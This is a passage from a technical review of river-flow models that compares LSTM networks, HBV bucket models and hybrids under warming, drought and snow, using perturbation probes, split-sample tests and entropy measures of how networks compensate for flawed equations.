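Klotz's objection is a good reason not to read the LSTM's loss of 20% as its prediction for a realistic future, but it is less convincing as a defense of using the LSTM for climate projections. HBV responded moderately to the same artificial weather because temperature affects its evaporation only through PET. Climate models also expect temperatures to rise clearly almost everywhere while the other influences on PET change less, or less predictably, and the artificial weather exaggerates this pattern. A network that confuses temperature with sunshine should therefore make a similar, though probably smaller, error on realistic projections.

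### When the answer depends on the training data

Software engineers call this kind of check metamorphic testing. They use it when they don't know a program's correct output but do know how two of its outputs should be related. For example, nobody may know the shortest driving time between two towns, but a route planner's answer should not get longer when a new road opens. Reichert, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Metamorphic testing of machine learning and conceptual hydrologic models*, applied the method to models fitted to CAMELS basins and extended it by comparing several kinds of model and varying how they trained or calibrated each one.

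The machine-learning models fitted the measured flows better, both in the years used for fitting and in later tests. But Reichert and colleagues found that the training data could affect how strongly these models responded to a changed input, and sometimes even the direction of the response. Two networks of the same design may therefore give similar results for past flows but opposite predictions of whether warming increases or decreases a river's flow. One trained LSTM passing such a test is thus weak evidence that another will pass. Even models that all responded in the expected direction differed in how much they responded.

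### A standard set of tests

HydroTuring, the benchmark by Li and colleagues, turns such expectations into 37 public tests, called probes: 24 for mass, seven for energy and six for momentum. Each probe generates new artificial weather from a random seed, so nobody can train a model on the test cases, and a model must pass on every seed. Half of the probes compare two or more runs of the same case. The bucket model that leaked 15% of its water but had an NSE of 0.93 failed the water-balance probe on all 20 seeds that Li and colleagues tried.

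They ran 32 models, three of which were reference models that obey the physics exactly. The one plain LSTM came from the same line of models as the global flood-forecasting system of Nearing and colleagues. These are the six probes, out of 11, that it failed:

| Change to the weather | Requirement | The LSTM's response |
|---|---|---|
| Air 3 °C warmer or cooler | Flow changes in the right direction by at least 10% of the change in PET | Right direction, but only 8.8% |
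| Largest storm enlarged up to tenfold | At least 10% of the added rain reaches the river | 7% |
| No rain for two years | Flow declines | Flow stayed near 0.3 mm a day |
| Snow falls as rain | Total flow changes by no more than 5% of that rain | Fell by 8.4% |
| A storm of 120 mm added | No later day has less flow | One day had 0.18 mm less |
| Same weather in hourly steps | Total flow differs by no more than 10% of the rain | Differed by 73.8% |

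The hourly test mostly shows that the network treats every time step as a day, a problem a user could avoid. The weak response to enlarged storms is more serious and fits the evidence that LSTM predictions level off in extreme rain.

If warming raises PET by 100 mm a year, this LSTM predicts that the river loses about 9 mm, while an exact bucket model predicts a loss of 20 mm. The LSTM's response was too weak on three of the five seeds, whereas the LSTMs around the Great Lakes predicted far too large a loss. The networks, their inputs and the basins all differ, so both results may be right. The response of LSTMs to warming is loosely tied to PET and can be wrong in either direction, so they apparently don't share one bias that a modeler could correct. Updating this LSTM's fixed description of the basin's climate made the effect of warming stronger, so part of its response also depends on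 that description.

Models with built-in structure passed the tests closest to their structure and failed others. The hybrid based on HBV passed the probes for warming and for enlarged storms. But when snowfall was changed to rain, its simulated flow dropped by an amount equal to 34.8% of that rain, and in another probe it simulated 10,040 mm of river flow during a period with 8,686 mm of rain. Li and colleagues also tested a network of mass-conserving units at five stages of its training. At every stage, the network closed the water budget to within 0.001% of the rain but failed between two and six other probes. At one late stage, it simulated less flow from a 60 mm storm on wet ground than on dry ground. It failed two probes after 27 passes through the training data and six after 2,707. This is only one network, but the results suggest that training for longer to match measured flow doesn't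 necessarily make a model more physical.

### What the pass rates leave out

Missing results also limit what can be concluded from the similar pass rates of process-based and AI-based models (76% and 74%). Of the 1,184 combinations of model and probe, 49% have no result, usually because the model doesn't output the quantities that the probe requires. The LSTM outputs only flow, so the benchmark could not score it on 26 of the 37 probes, including every test of whether it conserves water. A model that also outputs snow, soil water and evaporation can fail many more of the probes.

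Some failures also have little to do with how a basin responds to weather. In one probe, an irrigation scheme withdraws 380 mm of water over ten years, and 20 of the 27 models scored on it showed no change. Most of those 20 were probably not built to represent irrigation.

Another limit is that most probes use one invented catchment of 250 square kilometers, and whoever connects a model to the benchmark has to fill in any inputs the probes don't supply. The LSTM run used the properties of an average catchment and estimated some weather inputs from others. In an early run of the hybrid, one reasonable choice for a missing basin property changed two of its results. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't always tell whether a model is violating physics or is just far from its training data, which was also Klotz's objection. They plan to add tests on real basins but keep the weather artificial.

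### Who decides what is plausible?

Every perturbation test requires stating the right response in advance, and some of these statements are much safer than others. It is safe to say that a river can't respond to rain that hasn't fallen yet, or that water can't appear from nowhere. The claim that warming reduces river flow is less secure, since it fails where glaciers melt and had to be defended even for California. Claims about the size of the reduction depend on theory, including the choice of formula for potential evapotranspiration (PET).

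That choice matters a great deal in the Great Lakes test, where a loss of 6% to 9% counts as realistic because three process-based models produce it with the better of two PET formulas. But neither formula includes changes to the land surface caused by extra carbon dioxide, which altered runoff more than other factors did in research Jiang cited. The LSTM's loss of 20% is suspicious mainly because it was the same with either PET input, and that evidence holds even if the process-based models' figure is somewhat wrong.

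Li and colleagues try to make their standards depend less on their own judgment. Before a probe enters the benchmark, models with exact physics have to pass it and deliberately broken ones have to fail. Since mid-September 2026, two reviewers have also had to approve each new probe, and a committee of four to six people will settle disputes. This procedure can show that a limit separates sound models from broken ones in the invented basin, but not that the same limit suits every real river. In a desert, where almost all the rain already evaporates, raising PET by 100 mm might lower the flow by only a few millimeters. A correct model of that desert would then fail a rule that requires a 10 mm drop.

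Process-based models have an advantage in all these tests because the expected responses come from the same theory as their equations. The Great Lakes test, for example, checks whether a model's evaporation depends on PET, which HBV's equations already assume. HBV's good result shows that it applies the theory consistently, but hydrologists need measurements from rivers whose climate has already changed to find out whether the theory gives the right amount of water.

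## Accuracy in periods that became warmer or drier

Gauges have already recorded the flow of some rivers as their climate became warmer or drier. Southeastern Australia had more than a decade of drought, and much of Central Europe is now over a degree warmer than it was before 1990. Tests on these records compare predictions with measured flow rather than with theory.

### Bucket models in a drying climate

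The hydrologist Vít Klemeš proposed the differential split-sample test in 1986 as one of a scheme of four tests. The simplest calibrates a model on one part of a basin's record and evaluates it on another. A harder one evaluates the model in a neighboring basin. The differential test uses the same basin but evaluates the model in a period with a different climate from the calibration period. The most demanding changes both the basin and the climate.

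In 2012, Laurent Coron and colleagues ran a general form of the differential test on 216 basins in southeastern Australia. They calibrated three bucket models on successive ten-year stretches of each record and evaluated each calibrated version on the other stretches. All three models overestimated the average flow of drier years after calibration on wetter ones, and underestimated the flow of wetter years after calibration on drier ones. The errors grew with the change in rainfall but not with the change in temperature.

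Two years earlier, Jai Vaze and colleagues had suggested that bucket models calibrated on more than 20 years of data were generally usable in Australian basins if average rainfall was no more than about 15% lower or 20% higher than in the calibration period. The problem also occurs outside Australia and in more complex models. In 20 mountain basins in southern France, three bucket models of increasing complexity all made significant errors in ten-year average flow, whichever decade the modelers used for calibration. In *Lack of robustness of hydrological models*, Santos (2025) examined three process-based models in 352 basins in Denmark, France and Sweden, and notes that such models depend more on climate than hydrologists expected.

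The Millennium Drought in Australia, which lasted from about 1997 to 2009, was a harder test. Margarita Saft and colleagues found that some rivers carried less water during the drought than the same rainfall had produced before it. Bucket models consistently overestimated the flow in those basins, even though the models conserved water. Their predictions were unbiased in basins where the relationship between rain and flow had not changed, so low rainfall alone did not cause the errors.

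### Slow storage and unstable parameters

One suspected cause is that the models lack stores that fill and empty over many years. Suppose the groundwater under a basin holds 500 mm and releases a fifth of it, 100 mm, to the river each year. Rain normally replaces all 100 mm, but in a dry year it replaces only 70 mm. The river still receives 100 mm in a single dry year because the store was full when the year began. A model without this store can therefore fit a record with only isolated dry years well by adding about 100 mm of groundwater to the river every year. But in a ten-year drought the store shrinks, and in the tenth year it releases only 74 mm. The model then overestimates this part of the flow by 35%.

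HBV has a lower groundwater store that could in principle play this role, but that store must also supply the river during an ordinary dry summer, so it has to drain within months. At the 2% daily release rate in the earlier example, it loses half its water in about five weeks. Keirnan Fowler and colleagues have argued that many widely used models lack slow storage for droughts that last several years.

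Calibration may also be at fault. In a 2016 study of Australian basins, Fowler and colleagues found that many models that had failed a differential split-sample test could have done well in both the wet and the dry period with other parameter values, but calibration on one period had not selected those values.

*Beware of complexity bias* (2026) similarly argues that HBV performs worse than the LSTM in the American CAMELS basins mostly because its parameter values fit the calibration period but are no longer the best ones in the test period. This can happen with HBV's fast outflow, which equals K₀ times the water above the threshold UZL in the upper store. If the water never rises above UZL during calibration, K₀ has no effect. But calibration can also lower UZL until the water exceeds it in just one or two floods, and then set K₀ to whatever value fits those floods best.

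Suppose that the upper store reaches 32 mm in the largest calibration flood and that the simulated flow is 1 mm too low. A UZL of 30 mm and a K₀ of 0.5 add the missing 1 mm. If a faulty rain gauge caused the error, the model will wrongly add 15 mm of flow in a later flood that fills the store to 60 mm. HBV can therefore still overfit despite having few parameters, because a single event may determine some of them.

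How much the hybrid can help depends on which explanation is right. Training a network on hundreds of basins may produce more reliable parameters than calibrating on one record, but it can't add a store that HBV's equations lack.

### Central Europe before and after 1990

Models that learn entirely from data can also lose accuracy when the climate changes. *Hybrid models generalize better to warmer climate conditions* (Bohl, Wood and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 comparison by Bai, Liu and Xie in which one such model, an LSTM, lost more accuracy than bucket models did when the climate became drier or wetter than in training. The 2026 study adds a hybrid model and a warmer climate to the comparison.

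Bohl and colleagues used 918 basins in the Danube, Rhine and Rhône regions, leaving out rivers with large reservoirs. They trained or calibrated every model on 1960 to 1990 and tested it on 2000 to 2023, when the typical basin was 1.4 °C warmer. They also scored the models on each basin's five warmest test years, which were typically 2.0 °C warmer than the training period.

They changed the basins as well as the climate, as in Klemeš's most demanding test. They divided the basins into five random groups and predicted the flow in each group with networks trained on the other four, averaging five training runs. For HBV, they took parameters from the ten most similar basins and averaged the ten simulated flows. As a reference, they also ran HBV with parameters calibrated on each basin's own flow from 1960 to 1990. These are the median scores:

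| Model | KGE, 1960–1990 | KGE, 2000–2023 | KGE, five warmest years | NSE, 1960–1990 | NSE, 2000–2023 | NSE, five warmest years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Hybrid | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| HBV, borrowed parameters | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| HBV, calibrated on each basin | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.61 |

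The LSTM's lead over the hybrid in KGE shrank from 0.04 to 0.01 and then to zero. The differences in the two warmer periods were not statistically significant. The LSTM's NSE stayed clearly higher than the hybrid's in every period.

The components of KGE show why the two scores disagree. The correlation between the LSTM's flow and the measured flow stayed at 0.91 or 0.92, above the hybrid's 0.88. But in the warmer climate the LSTM's flow became about 6% too low on average, and its standard deviation fell from 92% to 85% of the measured value.

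NSE hardly registers such a loss of variability. For a simulation with the correct average flow,

$$\text{NSE} = 2\alpha r - \alpha^2$$

where r and α are the correlation and variability terms of KGE. With r at 0.92, a fall in α from 0.92 to 0.85 lowers NSE by only 0.005, but it lowers KGE by 0.06. A forecaster who mainly needs the right timing would still choose the LSTM. A planner who needs the right amount of water has less reason to.

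### Do hybrids generalize better?

According to the paper's full title, hybrids generalize better to a warmer climate than both process-based and purely data-driven models. Bohl and colleagues define generalizing as losing little accuracy, however accurate the model was at the start. By that definition, the comparison with the LSTM supports the claim. The median change in KGE within a basin was −0.05 for the LSTM and −0.02 for the hybrid, a statistically significant difference.

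The comparison with process-based models is much weaker evidence that built-in physical knowledge helps models generalize. HBV with borrowed parameters also lost 0.02, and its losses did not differ significantly from the hybrid's in either warmer period. The hybrid was already far more accurate than this version of HBV before the climate changed, and it remained so afterwards.

HBV calibrated on each basin lost 0.05, as much as the LSTM. This seems to favor the hybrid, but the comparison is uneven because the calibrated HBV's 1960–1990 score comes from the same flow data used to fit it, while the other models' scores come from basins they had not trained on. Some of HBV's loss is therefore the usual drop in accuracy when a model is applied outside its calibration data, and would probably have occurred without any warming. In the warmer climate, the LSTM and the hybrid were about as accurate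 in KGE as the calibrated HBV, even though they had no flow data from the basin being tested, which is an impressive result for rivers without gauges.

Unlike HBV, the hybrid did not keep the same parameters in both periods. Bohl and colleagues ran it separately for 1960–1990 and 2000–2023, so its network could estimate new static parameters, such as the soil's capacity and the melt rate, from the weather of the warmer period. This is legitimate because it uses no measured flow from the test period, and modelers could do the same with a climate projection. But the hybrid may have lost little accuracy partly because the network could adjust HBV, and not only because HBV's equations are stable. Running the hybrid on the later period with its 1960–1990 parameters would have separated the two effects. The version of HBV with borrowed parameters lost just as little accuracy without any adjustment,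 so the adjustment may not have mattered much.

The differences are also small. A referee for *Hybrid models generalize better to warmer climate conditions* (2026) asked whether they could fall within the models' uncertainty and whether warming had caused them. Averaging five training runs reduces the effect of chance in training. But the significance tests compare the models basin by basin, and neighboring basins share much of their weather, so the 918 basins provide weaker evidence than 918 independent cases would.

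It is harder to tell whether warming caused the LSTM's extra loss. If it did, the gap between the models should widen as the warming increases. Yet in the five warmest years the median change was −0.06 for the LSTM and −0.03 for the hybrid, so the gap stayed at 0.03. Five years may be too few to show a trend. But other things may also have changed between the two periods, such as the network of weather stations, and the study did not compare periods equally far apart in time that had the same climate.

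Even so, the LSTM's loss counts against the view that varied training data remove the need to extrapolate. The training basins range from high Alpine valleys to the lowlands of France and Germany, and their average temperatures differ by much more than 1.4 °C, so a basin that warmed by that amount usually stayed within the range of training temperatures. As in the tests around the Great Lakes, training on warmer basins apparently did not fully teach the network how a particular basin responds to warming.

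### Measured and simulated declines in flow

The same records can show whether LSTMs really overreact to warming, as the artificially warmed weather suggested. Bohl and colleagues compared how much the average flow had fallen since 1960–1990 in the measurements and in each model:

| | 2000–2023 | Five warmest years |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | −4.6% | −9.4% |
| LSTM | −8.5% | −12.6% |
| Hybrid | −7.6% | −10.1% |
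| HBV, borrowed parameters | −5.0% | −7.4% |

The LSTM exaggerated the decline in both periods. Its error was smaller than around the Great Lakes, where its predicted losses were two to three times those of the process-based models. A smaller error would be expected if the network does not fully separate the effects of warmth and sunshine, because the two still change together to some extent in real weather. The LSTM also exaggerated the decline in high flows, predicting a fall of 7.0% in 2000–2023, when the measured fall was 3.6%, and of 13.4% in the warmest years, when it was 9.7%.

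The hybrid and HBV both agreed well with the measured changes in high flows, with typical errors within a basin below 1.5 percentage points. For average flow, the hybrid exaggerated the decline in 2000–2023 almost as much as the LSTM did and was close to the measurements only in the five warmest years. HBV was nearly right in 2000–2023 but underestimated the decline in the warmest years. Bohl and colleagues describe both models as agreeing well with the measured changes, which is too generous to the hybrid for average flow.

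For low flows, by contrast, the hybrid came closest to the measured change in 2000–2023, and the LSTM was closest in the warmest years. HBV simulated a slight rise in low flows in 2000–2023, although measured low flows fell by about 1%.

### Floods and droughts in the warmest years

The hybrid's best results were for high flows. The table shows the median error in the total flow on the 1% of days with the most water:

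| Model | 1960–1990 | 2000–2023 | Five warmest years |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | −8.2% | −13.8% | −13.3% |
| Hybrid | −11.8% | −13.3% | −10.7% |
| HBV, borrowed parameters | −17.7% | −18.5% | −16.4% |
| HBV, calibrated on each basin | −13.5% | −15.9% | −16.6% |

All the models underestimated high flows. The LSTM was the most accurate in the climate it had trained on, but its error grew by more than half in the warmer climate, and the hybrid was more accurate in the warmest years. The LSTM's prediction ceiling is unlikely to explain the larger error, because the measured high flows had become smaller by then. Its exaggerated response to warming is a better explanation, because a model that removes too much water from the basin will also predict floods that are too small.

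In five years, only about 18 days in each basin are in the top 1%, and one wet week can account for most of them. The hybrid's error was even smaller in the warmest years than in its training period, more likely because of the particular floods in those years than because warming improved its accuracy.

Bohl and colleagues defined droughts as periods of at least 30 days in which the flow stayed in the lowest fifth of values for that time of year. All the models overestimated the flow during these periods. The hybrid's median error was 9.5% in 1960–1990 and 8.8% in the warmest years, and the LSTM's was 10.4% and 9.7%. The error of HBV with borrowed parameters rose from 8.8% to 15.5%, so it overestimated drought flow more as the climate warmed, much as bucket models did in Australia.

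HBV calibrated on each basin was by far the best model for droughts. It overestimated drought flow by less than 1% in both long periods and by 6.4% in the warmest years. Local measurements seem more useful for predicting how a nearly dry river behaves than anything the networks learned from other basins.

### The exception in snowy basins

The hybrid's advantage disappeared in basins where snow made up more than 30% of precipitation. Bohl and colleagues left out basins with more than 2% glacier cover, because HBV has no glaciers. The table gives the median KGE in the remaining snowy basins and in rainier ones:

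| Basins | Model | 1960–1990 | 2000–2023 | Five warmest years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowy | LSTM | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Snowy | Hybrid | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Snowy | HBV, borrowed parameters | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Rainy | LSTM | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Rainy | Hybrid | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Rainy | HBV, borrowed parameters | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.57 |

In rainy basins, the hybrid's median score did not fall between the two long periods. In snowy basins, all three models lost accuracy, and their losses did not differ significantly. The LSTM therefore stayed the most accurate there, even though it has no equation for snow and HBV represents snow explicitly.

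From April to July, when the snow melts, both HBV and the hybrid simulated too little flow. Over the whole of 2000–2023, the hybrid underestimated the average flow of snowy basins by 14%, HBV by 24% and the LSTM by 7%. Bohl and colleagues then compared the simulated snowpack with snow maps of Switzerland and Austria. The hybrid's snowpack held 24% too little water in 1960–1990, 26% too little in 2000–2023 and 33% too little in the warmest years. HBV's shortage grew from 22% to 37%.

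One possible cause is undercatch, which happens when gauges miss part of the falling snow, mostly because wind carries the flakes past them. An LSTM can learn to correct for this, as it can for missing rain, but HBV and the hybrid cannot. Bohl and colleagues left out HBV's usual correction factor for snowfall because it is difficult to estimate for basins without gauges.

The other candidate is HBV's melt rule. At 3 mm per degree above freezing, the rule predicts 3 mm of melt on a 1 °C day and 9 mm if that day becomes 2 °C warmer. But sunlight supplies much of the energy that melts snow, and that warming doesn't triple the sunlight. The rule works in the climate it was calibrated on because warm spring days also tend to be sunny. HBV's equation therefore contains much the same shortcut that the LSTM seems to learn from data.

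The errors probably come from both the melt rule and gauge undercatch. Melting the snow too early changes when water reaches the river but has little effect on how much arrives over 24 years, so the melt rule can't easily explain a 14% shortage of flow, but undercatch can. However, if gauges missed a constant share of the snow, the simulated snowpack would be short by about the same percentage in every period. Instead, the snowpack shortage grew as the climate warmed, as it would if the melt rule responded too strongly to temperature. Both snow maps come from models and are not pure measurements, though, and the Swiss one uses a simple temperature rule of its own.

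To fix these two faults, modelers could correct the snowfall data before running the model and replace the melt rule with one that calculates the energy reaching the snow. They could also calibrate the snow equations against measured snow. Bohl and colleagues suggest all three changes but did not test any of them in the hybrid. The LSTM also needs fixing because it underestimated summer flow in the warmest years, when its learned correction for missing snow may no longer have been accurate.

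### Training for errors that stay the same

In most of these failures, a model is accurate on average over its training years, but its errors depend on each year's climate. Ordinary training does little to prevent this because it minimizes total error, no matter how unevenly that error is spread across years.

Suppose a record contains eight wet years and two dry ones. One set of parameters fits the wet years exactly but overestimates flow in the dry years by 20%. Another overestimates flow by 8% in wet years and 10% in dry years. The average error is 4% for the first set and 8.4% for the second, so calibration yields the first. In a climate where most years are dry, the second would have the smaller average error.

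Modelers can change this by considering consistency when they choose parameters. *Moving beyond traditional model calibration* presents a method that divides the record into sub-periods and selects parameters that perform consistently across them. In the example, adding the difference between the errors in wet and dry years to the average error gives 24 for the first set and 10.4 for the second, so modelers would now choose the second.

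In *Improving Model Performance by Adapting the KGE Metric*, Jawad, Gupta and colleagues (2026) instead changed the score used in training. NSE and KGE both measure a simulation against the long-term average flow. A model that overestimates flow by 50 mm in dry years and underestimates it by 50 mm in an equal number of wet years still matches that average perfectly. They replaced the constant average with a benchmark that changes over time. They report that training with the new score improved both process-based and data-driven models in wet and dry years, which suggests that part of the problem is how modelers train both kinds.

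In 2026, Paul Astagneau and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the Central European study, published a method based on a related idea from causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to separate causes from coincidences. A model that has captured what drives a river's flow should make similar errors in every period, whatever the climate, while the errors of a model that relies on a coincidence should change when the coincidence weakens. The method therefore calibrates a model so that its errors stay stable over time. According to Bohl and colleagues, this can help a bucket model transfer to other periods in some circumstances, but makes it less accurate overall.

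Such training adds no hydrology to the model, so modelers could in principle use it for an LSTM as well as for HBV. But it can expose a false relationship only if that relationship fails somewhere in the training record. If warm years are equally sunny in every training period, a model that attributes the effect of sunshine to warmth will make the same errors in all of them, and the training will not correct those errors.

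## When the learned part compensates for wrong structure

The hybrid's good results in withheld regions and warmer years are evidence that built-in structure helps only if the structure produced them. A score for river flow measures the equations and the network together. If the network can change the parameters every day, it can make up for wrong equations, so the simulated flow may still look right.

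### One store that imitates two

Suppose a basin has two stores. The fast one releases half its water each day and the slow one releases 2%. After a storm, the fast store holds 40 mm and the slow one 100 mm, and no more rain falls. A modeler who wrongly assumes a single store lets a network choose its release rate each day. The last column shows the rate that reproduces the river's flow exactly:

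| Day | Fast store (mm) | Slow store (mm) | River flow (mm) | Single store (mm) | Release rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 100.0 | 22.0 | 140.0 | 15.7% |
| 2 | 20.0 | 98.0 | 12.0 | 118.0 | 10.1% |
| 3 | 10.0 | 96.0 | 6.9 | 106.0 | 6.5% |
| 4 | 5.0 | 94.1 | 4.4 | 99.1 | 4.4% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 83.4 | 1.7 | 83.5 | 2.0% |

No fixed rate could give the right flow on both days. A constant 15.7% would be right on the first day but would give 18.5 mm instead of 12.0 mm on the second. To set the right rate, the network has to estimate how much of the water would drain quickly. An LSTM can do this from its memory of recent weather, so that memory replaces the missing store.

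This substitution may fail outside the training data. Suppose a much larger storm leaves 300 mm in the fast store and 100 mm in the slow one. The river carries 152 mm, so the single store would have to release 38% of its 400 mm. If training never required a rate above 15.7% and the network's output goes no higher now, the model releases only 63 mm. It still conserves water and has no fixed ceiling, but it misses more than half of the flood. A model with both stores and the correct fixed rates would have simulated the flood without a network having to extrapolate.

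### A nonsensical model with a good score

Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2024), in *To bucket or not to bucket*, tested how far such compensation can go. They attached the same kind of LSTM to three sets of equations and let it reset every parameter daily. The first set, the Simple Hydrological Model, was a sensible structure, a slightly altered HBV with eight parameters. The second was a single bucket with two parameters, a release rate and a factor that scales evaporation. The third, which they called NonSense, sent rain and snowmelt through the slowest groundwater store first, then through a faster one, and finally through the soil, which drained into the river.

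They trained the hybrids on British basins with data from 1980 to 1997 and tested them on 1998 to 2008. These are the median NSE scores over 669 basins:

| Structure | Fixed parameters, calibrated on each basin | Daily parameters from a network |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible model | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| One bucket | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| NonSense | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| No equations (plain LSTM) | – | 0.87 |

Attaching a network raised the single bucket's score from far below the sensible model's to slightly above it. The NonSense hybrid beat the calibrated sensible model in 60% of basins. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues therefore advise against using a hybrid's flow scores to decide which equations best describe a basin.

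The bucket's result is less surprising given how much freedom the network had. It could release from 0.2% to 100% of the stored water on any day, and set evaporation from zero to one and a half times its usual value. Those limits rule out few plausible flow records. In reply to a referee, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues conceded that this hybrid "behaves as a LSTM variant".

The referee had proposed an even simpler model, in which flow equals the day's rain times a coefficient set by the network. The reply was that this model would very likely match the LSTM too. That can't be quite right, because its predicted flow would drop to zero on every day without rain. The model needs some store to carry water over to dry days, but one seems to be enough.

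The wrong structure still hurt performance, since the NonSense hybrid scored 0.07 below the LSTM. Training pushed its two groundwater stores to the fastest release that the designers' limits allowed, and wider limits might have raised its score. The parameter limits therefore constrained the model at least as much as the equations did.

The sensible hybrid's small deficit may have little to do with how it describes natural rivers. In 60 basins with little human influence, all large enough for daily data to capture changes in flow, it scored 0.87, compared with 0.88 for both the LSTM and the one-bucket hybrid and 0.82 for NonSense. Across all basins, the sensible hybrid's NSE was below zero in 44, compared with three for the LSTM. Most of those 44 were also among the worst for the sensible model without a network, which suggests that the input data contained errors a water-conserving model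 could not correct.

### Measuring how much the network intervenes

If the equations were perfect, the best parameters would be constant, so the way they vary can reveal that the network is compensating for flawed equations. In one British basin, the sensible hybrid's parameters mostly followed the seasons. In another, they jumped from day to day, and the network raised the NSE from 0.73 to 0.90, four times the gain in the first basin.

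Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues (2026), in *When physics gets in the way*, turned this idea into a measurement. They used entropy, which measures how widely a set of values is spread:

$$H(X) = -\int p(x) \ln p(x)\, dx$$

Here p(x) is the probability density of the values. If a parameter is spread evenly over a range of width w, its entropy is ln w. The entropy is 0 for a parameter spread evenly from 0 to 1, −2.3 for one spread evenly over a tenth of that range, and −4.6 for one spread evenly over a hundredth. The unit is the nat, and a lower number means less variation.

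They first tried this on an invented river, a single store whose flow they set to S^1.2/24. When a hybrid contained the correct equation, its network found the true parameters and kept them almost constant. When the hybrid instead contained two linear stores, or one linear store that could overflow, it fitted the flow practically as well, but only because the network varied the parameters with the basin's wetness. Entropy distinguished the right structure from the wrong ones, which NSE could not do.

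Another hybrid combined the correct equation with an unnecessary threshold. The network set the threshold to about zero and again recovered the true values. Compensation can therefore help modelers find a simpler and better structure, provided they inspect what the network has done.

The three structures tested on British rivers have different numbers of parameters, which makes the entropies of those parameters hard to compare. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues therefore measured the entropy of each network's 64 hidden states. They retrained the models and obtained these medians over 671 basins:

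| Model | Median NSE | Median entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LSTM | 0.865 | −151.2 |
| NonSense hybrid | 0.801 | −128.2 |
| Sensible hybrid | 0.839 | −113.1 |
| One-bucket hybrid | 0.852 | −111.0 |

The plain LSTM had the lowest entropy in 91% of basins, while the sensible hybrid did so in only eight basins. The researchers conclude that the equations usually made the task harder and that the hybrids predicted well because their networks compensated for the equations.

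### What entropy misses

The NonSense hybrid's low entropy is a reason to interpret the measure cautiously. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues examined one basin closely and found that the network had nearly disabled the model's structure. It kept the slowest store at an almost constant level, so water passed straight through. It also set the soil's capacity each day to about the amount of water already in the soil, so any new water spilled out at once. The capacity averaged 84 mm, compared with 399 mm in the version with fixed parameters. This left roughly a single store with a delay. In the same basin, the network also bypassed the slowest store of the sensible model, although this was not visible in the simulated flow.

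The study acknowledges that low entropy can therefore mean either that the equations are right or that they are easy to bypass. In their joint review of Álvarez Chaves and colleagues' preprint, Georgios Blougouras and Shijie Jiang similarly objected that many combinations of parameters can produce the same flow, so a network may settle on a convenient combination that has little physical meaning. They also asked whether the results would hold for networks of a different size or design.

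Entropy also depends on the scale of the hidden states. Two networks can predict nearly the same flow even if one has hidden states half as large and output weights twice as large. With 64 hidden states, that difference alone changes the entropy by 64 × ln 2, or about 44 nats, more than the gap between the LSTM and any of the hybrids. Training may keep the scales similar, but the ranking on real rivers seems weaker evidence than direct inspection of the stores and parameters. That inspection leaves little doubt that a network with enough freedom can bypass the equations it was given.

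### Checking quantities outside the training data

If a hybrid model's stores still represent the quantities they are named for, the model should simulate soil water, evaporation and snow realistically, even though its network was never trained on data for them. Defenders of hybrids usually make this argument against the criticism that the models' accuracy comes entirely from the network.

Acuña Espinoza and colleagues compared the simulated soil water with ERA5-Land, a global reconstruction of land conditions, but this check was too easy. The median correlation was 0.86 for the sensible hybrid, 0.85 for the NonSense hybrid and 0.82 for the single bucket. Soil water closely follows rain and evaporation, and all the models receive rain and PET as inputs. ERA5-Land is also the output of a model. The comparison rescaled both series to run from 0 to 1, so it tested the timing of wet and dry spells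 but not the amount of water.

A plain LSTM can provide the same information with the help of a small additional model. Lees et al. trained one to estimate soil water from an LSTM's cells and reached a correlation of 0.90. The additional model needs soil data for training and the hybrid does not, so the hybrid keeps an advantage for quantities that are rarely measured.

Evaporation and groundwater provide a more informative check. Feng, Liu and colleagues compared versions of their HBV hybrid with different daily parameters: β, which controls how much water passes through the soil, and γ, which controls evaporation. They checked evaporation against satellite-based estimates, and the share of flow that comes from groundwater against estimates derived from the flow records:

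| Daily parameters | Median NSE of flow | Correlation for evaporation | Correlation for groundwater share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.694 | 0.787 | 0.729 |
| β only | 0.711 | 0.790 | 0.692 |
| γ only | 0.712 | 0.833 | 0.726 |
| Both | 0.715 | 0.848 | 0.745 |

Letting either β or γ vary improved the simulated flow by almost the same amount. But varying γ also made the evaporation more realistic, as expected if HBV's evaporation equation was at fault. Varying only β left evaporation almost unchanged and made the groundwater share somewhat less realistic, which looks more like compensation. The groundwater differences are small, though, and varying both parameters did best on every measure. Checking quantities the model was not trained on can therefore help distinguish changes that improve flow almost equally.

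The groundwater check is also partly circular. HBV produces slow flow mainly by releasing water from its lowest store, so a hybrid that fits the river's slow flow will tend to get the groundwater share right.

The snow results support the defense less. The hybrid's network did not correct the shortage of snow that Bohl and colleagues found in the Alps, even though the flow scores were good.

Parameter maps provide another kind of evidence. When modelers calibrate each basin separately, neighboring basins often end up with very different values. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues credit the early work on parameter learning by Tsai, Feng and colleagues with finding smooth spatial patterns instead. In the tests on ungauged regions, the map of a static β also changed little when whole regions were left out of training. These results suggest that the equations lead the network toward a consistent description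 of the land. But they cover only parameters that stay fixed over time, and they don't show that the maps would remain stable if the network were trained on only a few dozen basins. How well hybrids work with small datasets is still an open question.

### How many parameters should vary?

In the critical studies, the network could change every parameter daily, but in the HBV hybrid used for most of the tests on new regions, floods and warmer years, it could change only two. Before either critical study appeared, the hybrid's developers had warned against letting more parameters vary daily. Feng, Liu and colleagues wrote that many parameters, such as groundwater release rates, should stay constant. They also wanted modelers to justify each daily parameter with a physical mechanism, measure its effect and keep its influence small.

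In the group's later global hybrid, three parameters can vary over time. Ji and colleagues added the release rate of fast flow to β and the evaporation parameter, but kept the number low "to suppress overfitting". They set the static parameters with a separate network that receives only the fixed properties of the land. Weather therefore can't affect the soil's capacity in that model, whereas it did in the NonSense hybrid.

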